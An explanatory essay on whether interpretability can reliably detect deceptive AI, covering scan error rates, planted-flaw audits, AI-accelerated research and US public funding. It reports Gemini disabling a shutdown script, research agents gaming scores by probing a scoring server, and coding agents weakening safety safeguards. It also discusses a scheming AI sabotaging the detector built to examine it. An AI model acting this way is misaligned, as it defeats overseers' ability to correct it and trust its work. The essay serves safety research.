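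The claim that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" is out of date, since it has led Anthropic to the cause of a real fault in Claude Opus 4.6. The argument about length is stronger, but it only rules out a short explanation of *everything* a model does. An auditor might ask one question, such as whether the model is lying about a test result, and the answer to that could be short and accurate. The comparison with weather is also imperfect. A model may behave differently when it is being tested, so its behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to its later behaviour than past storms are to future ones.

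Hendrycks and Hiscott still want people to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They have a stake in this approach because Hendrycks helped develop it. The steering that exposed Claude Sonnet 4.5's misleading 0% score was a method of this kind. Their critique is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt complete reverse engineering than to doubt white-box methods in general.

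Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the goal of complete mechanistic understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares the alternatives to debugging a program by printing messages, where each run gives a small and possibly misleading clue. Mechanistic understanding is more like using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects AGI to look very different from current models, and argues that developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

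Gao's evidence of progress comes from models that his team trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. A well-known 2022 circuit for a simple behaviour included more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often understand one of these circuits in a day. He hopes to build an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and then use the lessons to build an interpretable GPT-2. He admits that every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of.

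One commenter replied that people can't fully understand a model because it absorbs more of the world's detail than anyone can hold in mind. Looking up only the details relevant to one question wouldn't give a certain answer, because that would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible and defends the research as a big bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded. Goodfire is more hopeful in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that the tools will arrive before companies widely deploy superintelligent models, though it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells interpretability.

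A more sympathetic commenter judged such research by whether it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If powerful AI arrives in 2027, the ambitious programme will probably need that help.

### What a scan result would mean

Nanda told Wiblin that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 models are deceptive, and a scan misses 10% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The scan would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive models and wrongly flag 45 of the 900 honest ones.

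| | Scan raises an alarm | Scan finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest models | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| All models | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

An alarm means about a 67% chance of deception (90 of 135), which is a good reason to delay a release and investigate. A clean result reduces the chance from 10% to about 1.2% (10 of 865). But if every deceptive model led to catastrophe, the remaining risk would still be about twelve times what Nanda's 99.9% standard allows.

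The answers also depend on how common deception is, which nobody knows. If only 10 of the 1,000 models were deceptive, the same scan would raise nine true alarms and about 50 false ones, so a flagged model would have only a 15% chance of being deceptive. If half the models were deceptive, almost one in ten clean results would be wrong.

A second check with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Only one deceptive model would pass both checks, along with about 812 honest ones, so the chance that a model passing both was deceptive would fall to about 0.12%. However, the two checks together would wrongly flag 88 honest models instead of 45. If the second check missed the same ten deceptive models as the first, it would add no protection.

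Nanda therefore recommends combining imperfect checks that fail in different ways. An interpretability tool can be worth having even if it is no more accurate than behavioural tests, provided it catches models they miss. Probes that need little compute could run all the time, for example, and trigger a more compute-intensive check when they detect something. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) proposes that regulators similarly combine evidence from probes, interventions on activations, and comparisons of a model before and after training. It treats none of the three as decisive, partly because evidence from inside a model might be as fragile as behavioural tests.

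Adding tools can also make an audit worse. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) asked an AI auditor to find behaviours they had planted in other models. With ordinary chat access, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When they added a white-box tool that steers a model towards honesty, success fell to 22.3%, partly because the steered models reported faults they did not have and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults. The best tool, a black-box one that tried many varied prompts, reached 58%. This supports Nanda's view that people underrate black-box methods, at least for models like these.

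No one has established how much safety the understanding gained so far provides. Barez, Wu and colleagues say in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for addressing the crucial failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

### How anyone would know the miss rate

The 10% miss rate in the example was an assumption. To measure a real one, researchers need models they already know are deceptive, so they plant flaws and count how many the scan misses.

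Suppose a scan catches all 30 planted flaws in a test. If its true miss rate is *m* and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − *m*)³⁰. For a miss rate of 10%, that is about 4%, so a scan that misses one flaw in ten would occasionally look perfect. With 95% confidence, all that researchers can conclude from *n* catches and no misses is that the miss rate is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

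which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Planted flaws, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

AuditBench contains 56 models, so a perfect score would bound a tool's miss rate at about 5%. That figure is optimistic, because the models have only 14 different behaviours between them, each planted in four ways. If a tool that catches one version of a behaviour always catches the other three, there are only 14 independent cases, and the bound is 19%.

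Auditing scores are far from perfect and depend heavily on how the researchers planted the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, even with ten guesses per run. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours, but the easier models had learned them from documents describing the behaviour and the harder ones from conversations demonstrating it. The harder models had also gone through more effective training against confessing. A stronger auditor would probably do better on both groups, but the miss rate on one would still be a poor guide to the miss rate on the other.

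Even when researchers plant a flaw in a model to test a tool, they can't be certain that the model will show it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 AuditBench models cleanly showed their planted behaviour, meaning that it appeared in more than half of a model's responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than in an ordinary model's. A tool that finds nothing in one of the other six may be partly right, so counting that result as a miss can make the tool look worse than it is.

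### Why planted flaws may not resemble natural ones

A test on 3,000 planted flaws would still reveal little about natural flaws if the planted ones were easier to find, and there is evidence that many are. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models that had each been given extra training on a narrow subject. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first few tokens of text unrelated to that subject. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the difference still pointed to words such as "culinary".

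An AI auditor with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as auditors that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is so clear because all the training examples have something in common. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned the planted flaw less well. A natural flaw could develop gradually over a long and varied training process and leave no such trace. A tool that relied on the trace could therefore get a perfect score on tests with planted flaws and still miss natural ones.

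Planted deception may also differ from the kind that detectors need to catch. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare it with animal behaviour. A dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden, has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false about their hand. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog, whereas a model that deliberately fails a safety test to get itself released is like the poker player. A detector that works on one may not work on the other.

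Researchers have looked for more realistic examples of deception. They can put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages it to deceive, but the model may only be playing a role. They can also collect cases where the model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Researchers can label these cases as deceptive with more confidence, but a detector tested only on them may be picking up the written statement. People most need a detector for deception that a model never writes down.

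Natural misbehaviour is difficult to label too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes an experiment in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's chain of thought suggested that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Anyone who had labelled the original behaviour as scheming in a test set would have penalised detectors that correctly classified it as not scheming.

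In November 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that existing models never deceived strategically in natural settings. More recent attacks and cover-ups by models may provide better test cases if investigators can work out what the models were trying to do. Smith and colleagues say that nobody can yet test whether detectors work on strategic deception, not that the detectors will fail. They add that developers would need evidence that a detector works before taking a costly step like pausing deployment because of its alarm.

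### When a clean result does harm

A scan with an unknown miss rate can still reduce risk, as long as people don't drop other precautions because of it. To extend the invented example, suppose every deceptive model would cause a disaster if nothing stopped it, and containment and monitoring would stop 90% of these disasters. If the company has a scan, it releases only models that pass.

| Risk of disaster per released model | No scan | Scan that misses 10% | Scan that misses 50% |
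|---|---|---|---|
| With containment and monitoring | 1% | 0.12% | 0.55% |
| Without them | 10% | 1.2% | 5.5% |

Even the worse scan almost halves the risk if the company keeps its other safeguards. But if the company drops them after a clean result, the risk is 1.2% even when the scan works as advertised, compared with 1% if it had never had a scan. If the scan's true miss rate is 50%, the risk is 5.5%, and the company may not find out until something goes wrong.

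A tool is most likely to give false reassurance when it has done well on an easy test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts and still miss strategic deception entirely.

A warning is easier to check than a clean result because it can give investigators a specific lead, as it did with Opus 4.6's Russian replies. For now, interpretability is therefore more useful for finding reasons to delay a release than for showing that a release is safe.

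## What happens when AI does the research on both sides

Interpretability would be ready sooner if AI took over much of the research. But AI is also helping companies build stronger models, so the outcome depends on which kind of research it speeds up more.

### How large the speed-up would have to be

Suppose interpretability needs *I* more years of work at human pace and powerful AI needs *P*. If AI makes interpretability research *b* times as fast and capabilities research *a* times as fast, they will take *I*/*b* and *P*/*a* years. Interpretability comes first only if *I*/*b* is less than *P*/*a*, which is the same as

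*b*/*a* > *I*/*P*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI's help interpretability would take six years (*I* = 6) and powerful AI would take two (*P* = 2). Interpretability would then arrive four years after powerful AI. If AI makes capabilities research three times as fast, powerful AI arrives in eight months. To finish six years of work before then, interpretability research would have to go more than nine times as fast.

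If *b* were also 3, interpretability would still come second, but it would be 16 months late instead of four years. If capabilities research keeps going at triple speed, those 16 months bring as much progress as four years at the original speed, so the shorter delay may be less manageable than it sounds for a company that plans to keep its first powerful systems contained.

A ninefold speed-up is also hard to achieve because it has to apply to the whole project. If people still had to do more than a ninth of the work at their own pace, *b* would stay below nine however quickly AI did the rest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) makes a similar point about the company's own work, where the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks as automation progresses.

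The model treats *a* and *b* as constants, but both should rise as AI improves. The largest speed-ups will probably come from AI that can replace the best researchers, so they can't help solve interpretability before that AI exists. Suppose that AI arrives in one year and superintelligence a year later. After a year at human pace, five of the six years of interpretability work would remain, and AI would have to do that work in one year. Automation could therefore get interpretability ready before superintelligence, but the company would have to decide whether to trust its AI researchers before interpretability was ready.

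### How much AI speeds up capabilities research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a follow-up report, estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

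OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase in the completion rate may not be due only to a change in ability. The rate also doesn't measure how much faster research is going, because someone has to notice and fix the failures, and experiments still have to wait for chips. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, and its September report found that high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

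A survey in the November report comes closer to measuring *a*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. A team of six with agents would then be worth as much as a team of ten without them, so the agents would multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. But the researchers were answering a hypothetical question about labour, and the pace of progress also depends on chips.

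METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the most direct estimate, that Anthropic's progress was about twice its earlier rate. This estimate led the AI Futures Project to its figure of a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

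In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the acceleration may instead be a one-off gain from training models to reason at length, which Anthropic got a year after OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, and coding agents were then too weak to have been the cause. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. If this explanation is right, *a* is closer to 1 than METR's estimate suggests.

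A much larger number comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

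It would be a mistake to conclude that *a* is 7:

- Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer.
- gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI was catching up. It had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once.
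- Two broader measures of capability show no such break in the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggests that models may differ in how well they use a longer output, but it presents this as a hypothesis.

Whether *a* keeps growing depends on a feedback loop in which better AI does more research and so produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees new evidence that this loop is strong. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed although its training compute did not grow faster, so extra research labour seems to help even without extra chips. He still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

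In the invented example, if *a* is now about 1.7 and stays there, powerful AI arrives in 14 months, and interpretability research would have to speed up more than fivefold to finish first. This calculation works only for estimates that assume research continues at human pace. Forecasts that AI will replace the best researchers in 2027 already include the acceleration, so dividing them by *a* would count it twice.

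### How much AI speeds up interpretability

The evidence on *b* is less direct because it consists of scores on particular tasks. The clearest gain is in labelling features. If a person took one minute to label each of the 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, the job would take about 250 working years. AI made the job practical, which is a very large speed-up, but finding a hidden aim requires much more than a list of labelled features.

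AI agents can also run alignment audits from start to finish, but they have often missed planted flaws, and mechanistic tools have not reliably helped them. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which agents got no clear benefit from activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The natural language autoencoder did help when the auditor had no training data, so the problem may be limited to particular tools.

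*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents do interpretability research. Ten agent set-ups attempted 20 tasks that involved using sparse autoencoders to find out how a model represents a concept. The agents made real discoveries but remained well behind experts overall. They came close to expert level at distinguishing the target concept's feature from features for similar concepts, but did much worse at using what they had found to steer the model's output. They sometimes designed an experiment that ruled out a false lead, then misread the result.

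Agents have done better in neighbouring areas of alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. The agents were compared with 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop a method. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the humans, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

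The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they could test an idea, see its score and revise it, whereas the humans submitted ideas without that feedback. Still, starting the agents from the humans' ideas did not improve the agents' results, which suggests that they needed little expert guidance on these problems.

In an earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a much weaker model as its teacher. This resembles the problem people will face in overseeing AI smarter than they are. The score measures how much of the gap between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability the training recovers. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Built AI to Solve Alignment. The AI Tried to Cheat* (2026) reports scores of 97% for the agents and 23% for human researchers. The agents' work took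 five days and cost $18,000.

On new tasks, the method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics but only 47% in reviewing code, where answers are less clear-cut, according to *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*.

These results make a large *b* plausible for problems that can be scored well, but not yet for interpretability as a whole. More staff would also speed up the work. OpenAI's tally of work on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, which EconoTimes attributes partly to new hires and partly to the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. The tally covers all safety work, and even a 77% increase in interpretability staff would give much less than the fivefold speed-up in the example.

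### Whether interpretability gives an agent good feedback

Chen and colleagues chose their problems partly because each already had a public benchmark. An agent could train a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, get a score and try something else. They contrast these problems with others, such as getting a model's answers to reflect what it has learned, where a person has to judge the answers and may miss errors.

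Some interpretability research can be scored just as easily. A computer can measure how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs a model's activations, whether a neuron's description predicts when it will fire, or whether suppressing the model's representation of "Texas" changes its answer from "Austin". AI agents could probably improve all these scores quickly. But Google DeepMind's team improved its autoencoders' reconstruction scores without learning what the improvement was useful for, and agents could repeat that mistake more quickly.

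By turning to proxy tasks, the team has made interpretability easier to automate, because an agent can measure its progress on these tasks. Complete reverse engineering is harder to automate because every technique scores zero on the strictest tests, so an agent can't tell which attempt came closest.

The main difficulty is that explanations can be plausible but wrong. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designed its own experiments to explain circuits and seemed competitive with earlier human analyses, but the apparent agreement hid problems. The agent's answers can vary substantially from run to run, and an agent may match a published explanation simply because that explanation was in its training data.

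Agents also exploit weak scoring. In the weak-to-strong study, one guessed the most common answers to maths problems, another probed the scoring server for the correct labels, and a third ran code to get answers directly. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post on automated research at Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that spent some of its time gaming the metric. A researcher who knew the task well missed this, and the team found out only when it analysed the logs.

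AI can help with checking as well. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reviews interpretability research by examining the code and data as well as the paper. The agent agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time and found 51 problems they had missed. A check like this can catch results that don't reproduce or don't generalise, and if it is cheap enough to run, *b* will depend less on how fast people can review papers. It helps less when an experiment runs correctly but measures the wrong thing.

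### Using an AI to build the tool that examines it

A company will want its most capable AI to do interpretability research, but that is also the AI it most needs to examine. If the AI has a hidden aim, it could build a detector that finds every flaw researchers planted as a test but misses that aim. It could also deliberately do worse research than it is capable of.

AI agents' access to safety tools is already a practical problem. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Weakened safeguards are dangerous whatever the reason, though the incident doesn't establish that the agents wanted to escape detection.

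*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even honest agents with no hidden aim could lead people to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe. To decide whether to release a model, a company has to combine many research results into one estimate of risk. Those results may share mistakes, because the agents that produced them share weights, training and data. If five studies share an error, they give no more protection against it than one. Human researchers have shared biases too, but a company that replaces them with thousands of copies of one model loses much of the variety among them.

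One way to reduce this circularity is to have a weaker, better-understood model examine the stronger one. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, is optimistic about this because different models may come to represent the world in similar ways. Transluce's *Research* describes a related project to train specialised models that are superhuman at answering questions about other models' behaviour. A specialist might be good at this without being dangerous in other ways. But a model that people trust only because it is weak will probably speed up the research less.

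Another way is to automate the work in stages. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, suggests using AI first for empirical research, including research on how to evaluate AI's work and detect scheming. People could then use the improved checks when they give AI problems whose answers are harder to judge. Any scheming AI would complicate this plan from the first stage.

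People can also test a finished tool without trusting whoever built it. Once the AI has finished its work, they could plant new flaws in models the AI has never seen and count how many the tool misses. This would expose a tool tuned to known tests. It would be less likely to reveal that the tool misses one particular aim that arose naturally, since planted flaws may not resemble natural ones.

### The hope that AIs will find the solution

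Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In his November 2026 interview with Patel, he expected better grading and fixes for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing what was asked) to help for the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AIs will work out the solution while rapidly improving themselves.

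Several approaches together could do better than any one of them. If four independent approaches each had a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 87%. The real figure is probably lower because they could all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising every test. AIs would also have to find the solution during the period in which Christiano thinks people could lose control. He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions.

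Nanda's pessimism about interpretability is about what human researchers can achieve. He thinks AIs could well do thousands of years' worth of expert work before superintelligence arrives, and he can't predict what they would find. They might, for example, inspect every feature in a model in detail. But he suspects that AIs should first work on other ways of overseeing and controlling AI.

The optimists' best argument is that much of the work in interpretability can be divided among many agents. Tracing a million circuits by hand would take one person about 1,000 years, but 1,000 agents working at the same pace could do it in one year. Many experiments also need few chips. For example, training a natural language autoencoder for a mid-sized model takes far less compute than training a leading model. If a shortage of compute limits capabilities research more than interpretability research,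 interpretability could gain ground even though the same AI works on both. This argument is weaker for the largest models, where interpretability experiments need more compute, and it assumes that the agents' explanations are right.

Companies also choose what their agents work on. In its September report, OpenAI says an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but warns that nobody can assume safety will keep pace. In the invented example, a company whose agents tripled the speed of both kinds of research could move some agents from capabilities to interpretability. If that raised *b* to 5 and lowered *a* to 1.5, interpretability would be solved in just over 14 months, shortly before powerful AI arrived at 16 months. The plan would fail if a rival kept its agents on capabilities, because the rival would reach powerful AI in eight months.

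## How governments can speed up interpretability

Governments can fund extra interpretability research without any company having to give up its lead. How much this funding helps depends on what the field is short of.

### What the field is short of

Few researchers work on interpretability. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and interpretability is only part of that. The estimate probably misses academics who don't think of their work as safety research. Still, more than four times as many AI researchers (2,778) answered Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, and they are only a fraction of the people working on AI.

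Companies don't publish what they spend on interpretability, so any comparison of budgets is crude. Matthew Marge, who manages a research programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, puts the money already spent on AI in general at $3 trillion in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026). A bill introduced in Congress in September 2026 would spend $10 million over five years on interpretability and one other subject, or one dollar for every 300,000 spent on AI. Marge doesn't break the $3 trillion down, but even if it were a hundred times too high, the bill would spend only one dollar for every 3,000.

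Computing power is also a problem for researchers outside the companies. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A university team would need eleven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Closed models such as GPT-6 Astra are even harder to study, because customers can buy their outputs but not their activations.

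Finally, the field has too few agreed measures of success. Without a good test of whether a tool finds a model's hidden aims, a funder can't easily tell which projects have worked.

Each public measure relieves a different shortage. The timings here are rough estimates.

| Shortage | Measure | How soon it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Grants and fellowships | Months for people switching from related fields, five years or so for new PhD students |
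| Computing power | Shared facilities and cloud credits | Months |
| Access to leading models | Research agreements with companies | Months, once a company agrees |
| Measures of success | Standards and public test sets | A year or more |
| Customers for interpretable systems | Procurement rules and purchase commitments | Only once there are measures of success |

### Grants, prizes, agreements and procurement

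The most detailed American plan is a June 2025 memo by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It proposes that the government fund interpretability research, sign research agreements with companies and specialist organisations, and prefer interpretable systems when it buys AI for high-stakes uses.

The memo lists several ways to provide the funding, which suit different recipients. A grant pays in advance, so a university group can use it to hire people, but the funder loses the money if the work fails. A prize pays only for success, but entrants have to cover their own costs until they win. With a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet if somebody makes it to a set standard. In 2009, donors pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries.

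Such a standard is much harder to write for interpretability than for a vaccine. A government that wanted to reward a scan for missing at most 1% of flaws would need about 300 independent planted flaws to check the claim, but AuditBench has only 14 different behaviours. Paying for a larger test set would therefore be a good first step, since a company has little reason to build one for its rivals. If the government kept some of the flaws secret, entrants couldn't tune their tools to them. The test set would still be a poor guide to how well a scan finds natural flaws unless its designers made the planted ones more realistic.

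FAS also suggests tax credits for companies that do interpretability research, but these credits could be poor value. If a company already spends $100 million on interpretability and a 20% credit leads it to spend $110 million, the government gives up $22 million in tax to get $10 million of extra research.

Of the three proposals, only the research agreements could give outside researchers access to the internals of the leading closed models, although the companies would have to agree. Government experts would attack AI systems to find national security weaknesses, and interpretability researchers would try to find the causes and fix them. Agencies know about threats that companies don't, so both sides have something to gain.

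FAS suggests that agencies count a system's opacity as a cost when they compare bids. If one supplier bids $10 million for an opaque system and another bids $10.5 million for a more interpretable one, an agency could add 10% to the first bid for the risk of undetected faults, and the second supplier would win. The agency would need to rank systems by interpretability, and FAS concedes that this is currently difficult and that standard metrics may be premature. Until there is a sound ranking, a supplier could win contracts with explanations that read well but are false.

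Even the simplest of these measures, ordinary research grants, would take a while under the memo's plan. A White House council would first name interpretability a strategic priority. The budget office would then tell agencies to follow the council's priorities, the agencies would write budget requests, Congress would vote on the money, and only then could the agencies invite proposals.

### Bau's case for shared infrastructure

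David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, has worked on two of the shortages. FAS cites Bau and colleagues for a proposed working group on interpretability and control standards at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Bau also leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared research facility that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) backed with $9 million in 2024.

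The facility lets dozens of research groups study the same large model without each buying the chips to run it. It keeps one copy of the model running, which they share much as astronomers share a telescope. A researcher sends a short program that specifies which activations to record or change, and the facility runs it and returns the results. Someone with a laptop could suppress the representation of "Texas" in a model that needs the memory of eleven high-end chips.

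A facility like this can expand in months, and it would be even more useful if AI agents took over much of the experimental work, because research would then be limited more by access to models than by money for salaries. But it can only host models whose weights are public. A company could offer the same service for a closed model by running outsiders' experiments itself and returning the results. The company would have to accept some risk that the activations reveal commercial secrets, though a research agreement could limit what it returns.

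NSF is adding computing power for science more generally. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, reports on a new centre that will widen access for AI researchers. NSF has also announced regional hubs for research that uses AI. Interpretability researchers may benefit from both, but they will compete with everyone else who needs chips.

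### AI Forge

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, AI control (keeping systems within the limits their operators set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack). DARPA and NSF announced the programme, AI Forge, on June 1, 2026, and are running it with NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Marge argues in DARPA's press announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), that some problems need both the models and chips that companies have and the foundational research that universities have.

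The guide for applicants, DARPA's *AI Forge*, sets five interpretability challenges, which it drew partly from a workshop with eight leading AI companies:

1. Scale up methods that show what *causes* a model's behaviour, so that operators can predict and audit it.
2. Find out why a system failed after a long series of interactions, without access to its internals.
3. Automate explanations for different users and types of data, and keep checking that they are true.
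4. Make an AI agent's goals, plans, use of tools and memory traceable.
5. Evaluate AI systems that do science at a level beyond human experts.

DARPA evidently uses "interpretability" broadly, since the second challenge is explicitly black-box and the fifth is mostly about judging scientific results. The first is closest to the experiments on the Dallas circuit. The third is probably the most important for scanning a whole model, because people can't do that by hand. DARPA warns that careless automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives".

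GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the website of the programme's research forum, lists only two interpretability challenges on the agenda for the second round. One is to predict emerging failures, and the other is to establish their causes and how to correct them. Judging AI-generated science has moved to a new research area called AI assurance. Automated interpretability no longer has its own challenge, which is a pity if it is what the field most needs. Researchers could still propose it as a way of predicting failures.

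AI Forge projects work much like small, fast grants. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* explains that a university submits a five-page abstract to Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum. A council led by DARPA and NSF invites some applicants to pitch and picks the winners, who get 12 months to produce results. Winners should normally release their work under a permissive open-source licence so other researchers and companies can use it.

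In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request for information, DARPA expected to make several awards a year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round was capped at $1.5 million per project. Cloud computing is extra and has no fixed ceiling, which is sensible for research whose costs are hard to predict.

DARPA's published plans don't give a total budget, so this estimate is rough. If "several" means six awards a year at $1.5 million each, and a third of them are for interpretability, the field would get $3 million a year. That would pay for 12 researchers at $250,000 each, including overheads. They would be a welcome addition to a small field, but are unlikely to change the pace much unless one of them has a very good idea.

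Interest among universities far exceeds the number of awards. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request. The rules also exclude some capable people. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Each university may submit only one abstract per round across all the research areas, so a university with strong groups in both interpretability and adversarial robustness has to choose between them.

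The first round of applications has closed. The forum's website lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. These counts may be out of date, but DARPA's programme page still describes the forum as yet to be established. According to the June announcement, it was due to launch in the summer.

### Other public money

The September bill is the Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act, which Representative August Pfluger of Texas introduced as a companion to a bipartisan Senate bill. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Pfluger Introduces Bill to Make AI More Transparent and Attack-Resistant* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security would run two prize competitions, one for interpretability and one for adversarial robustness. If the two shared the $10 million equally, interpretability would get $1 million a year. This might attract students and independent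 researchers, but it would make little difference to a company that already has an interpretability team.

Federal agencies have committed far more money to using AI in science than to understanding how AI works. In July 2026 they committed over $5 billion to 278 projects that use AI to speed up research (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). The average project will get about $18 million, which is more than the Pfluger bill would spend in five years.

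Meanwhile, basic research budgets may be cut. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the White House's senior science adviser told Congress federal research funding would fall overall in 2027. CGS's *FY2027 Budget and Appropriations Table* (2026) lists $8.75 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026 and an administration request of $3.96 billion for 2027, a 55% cut. The administration requested $350 million for the NSF directorate behind AI Forge, down from $618 million in 2025.

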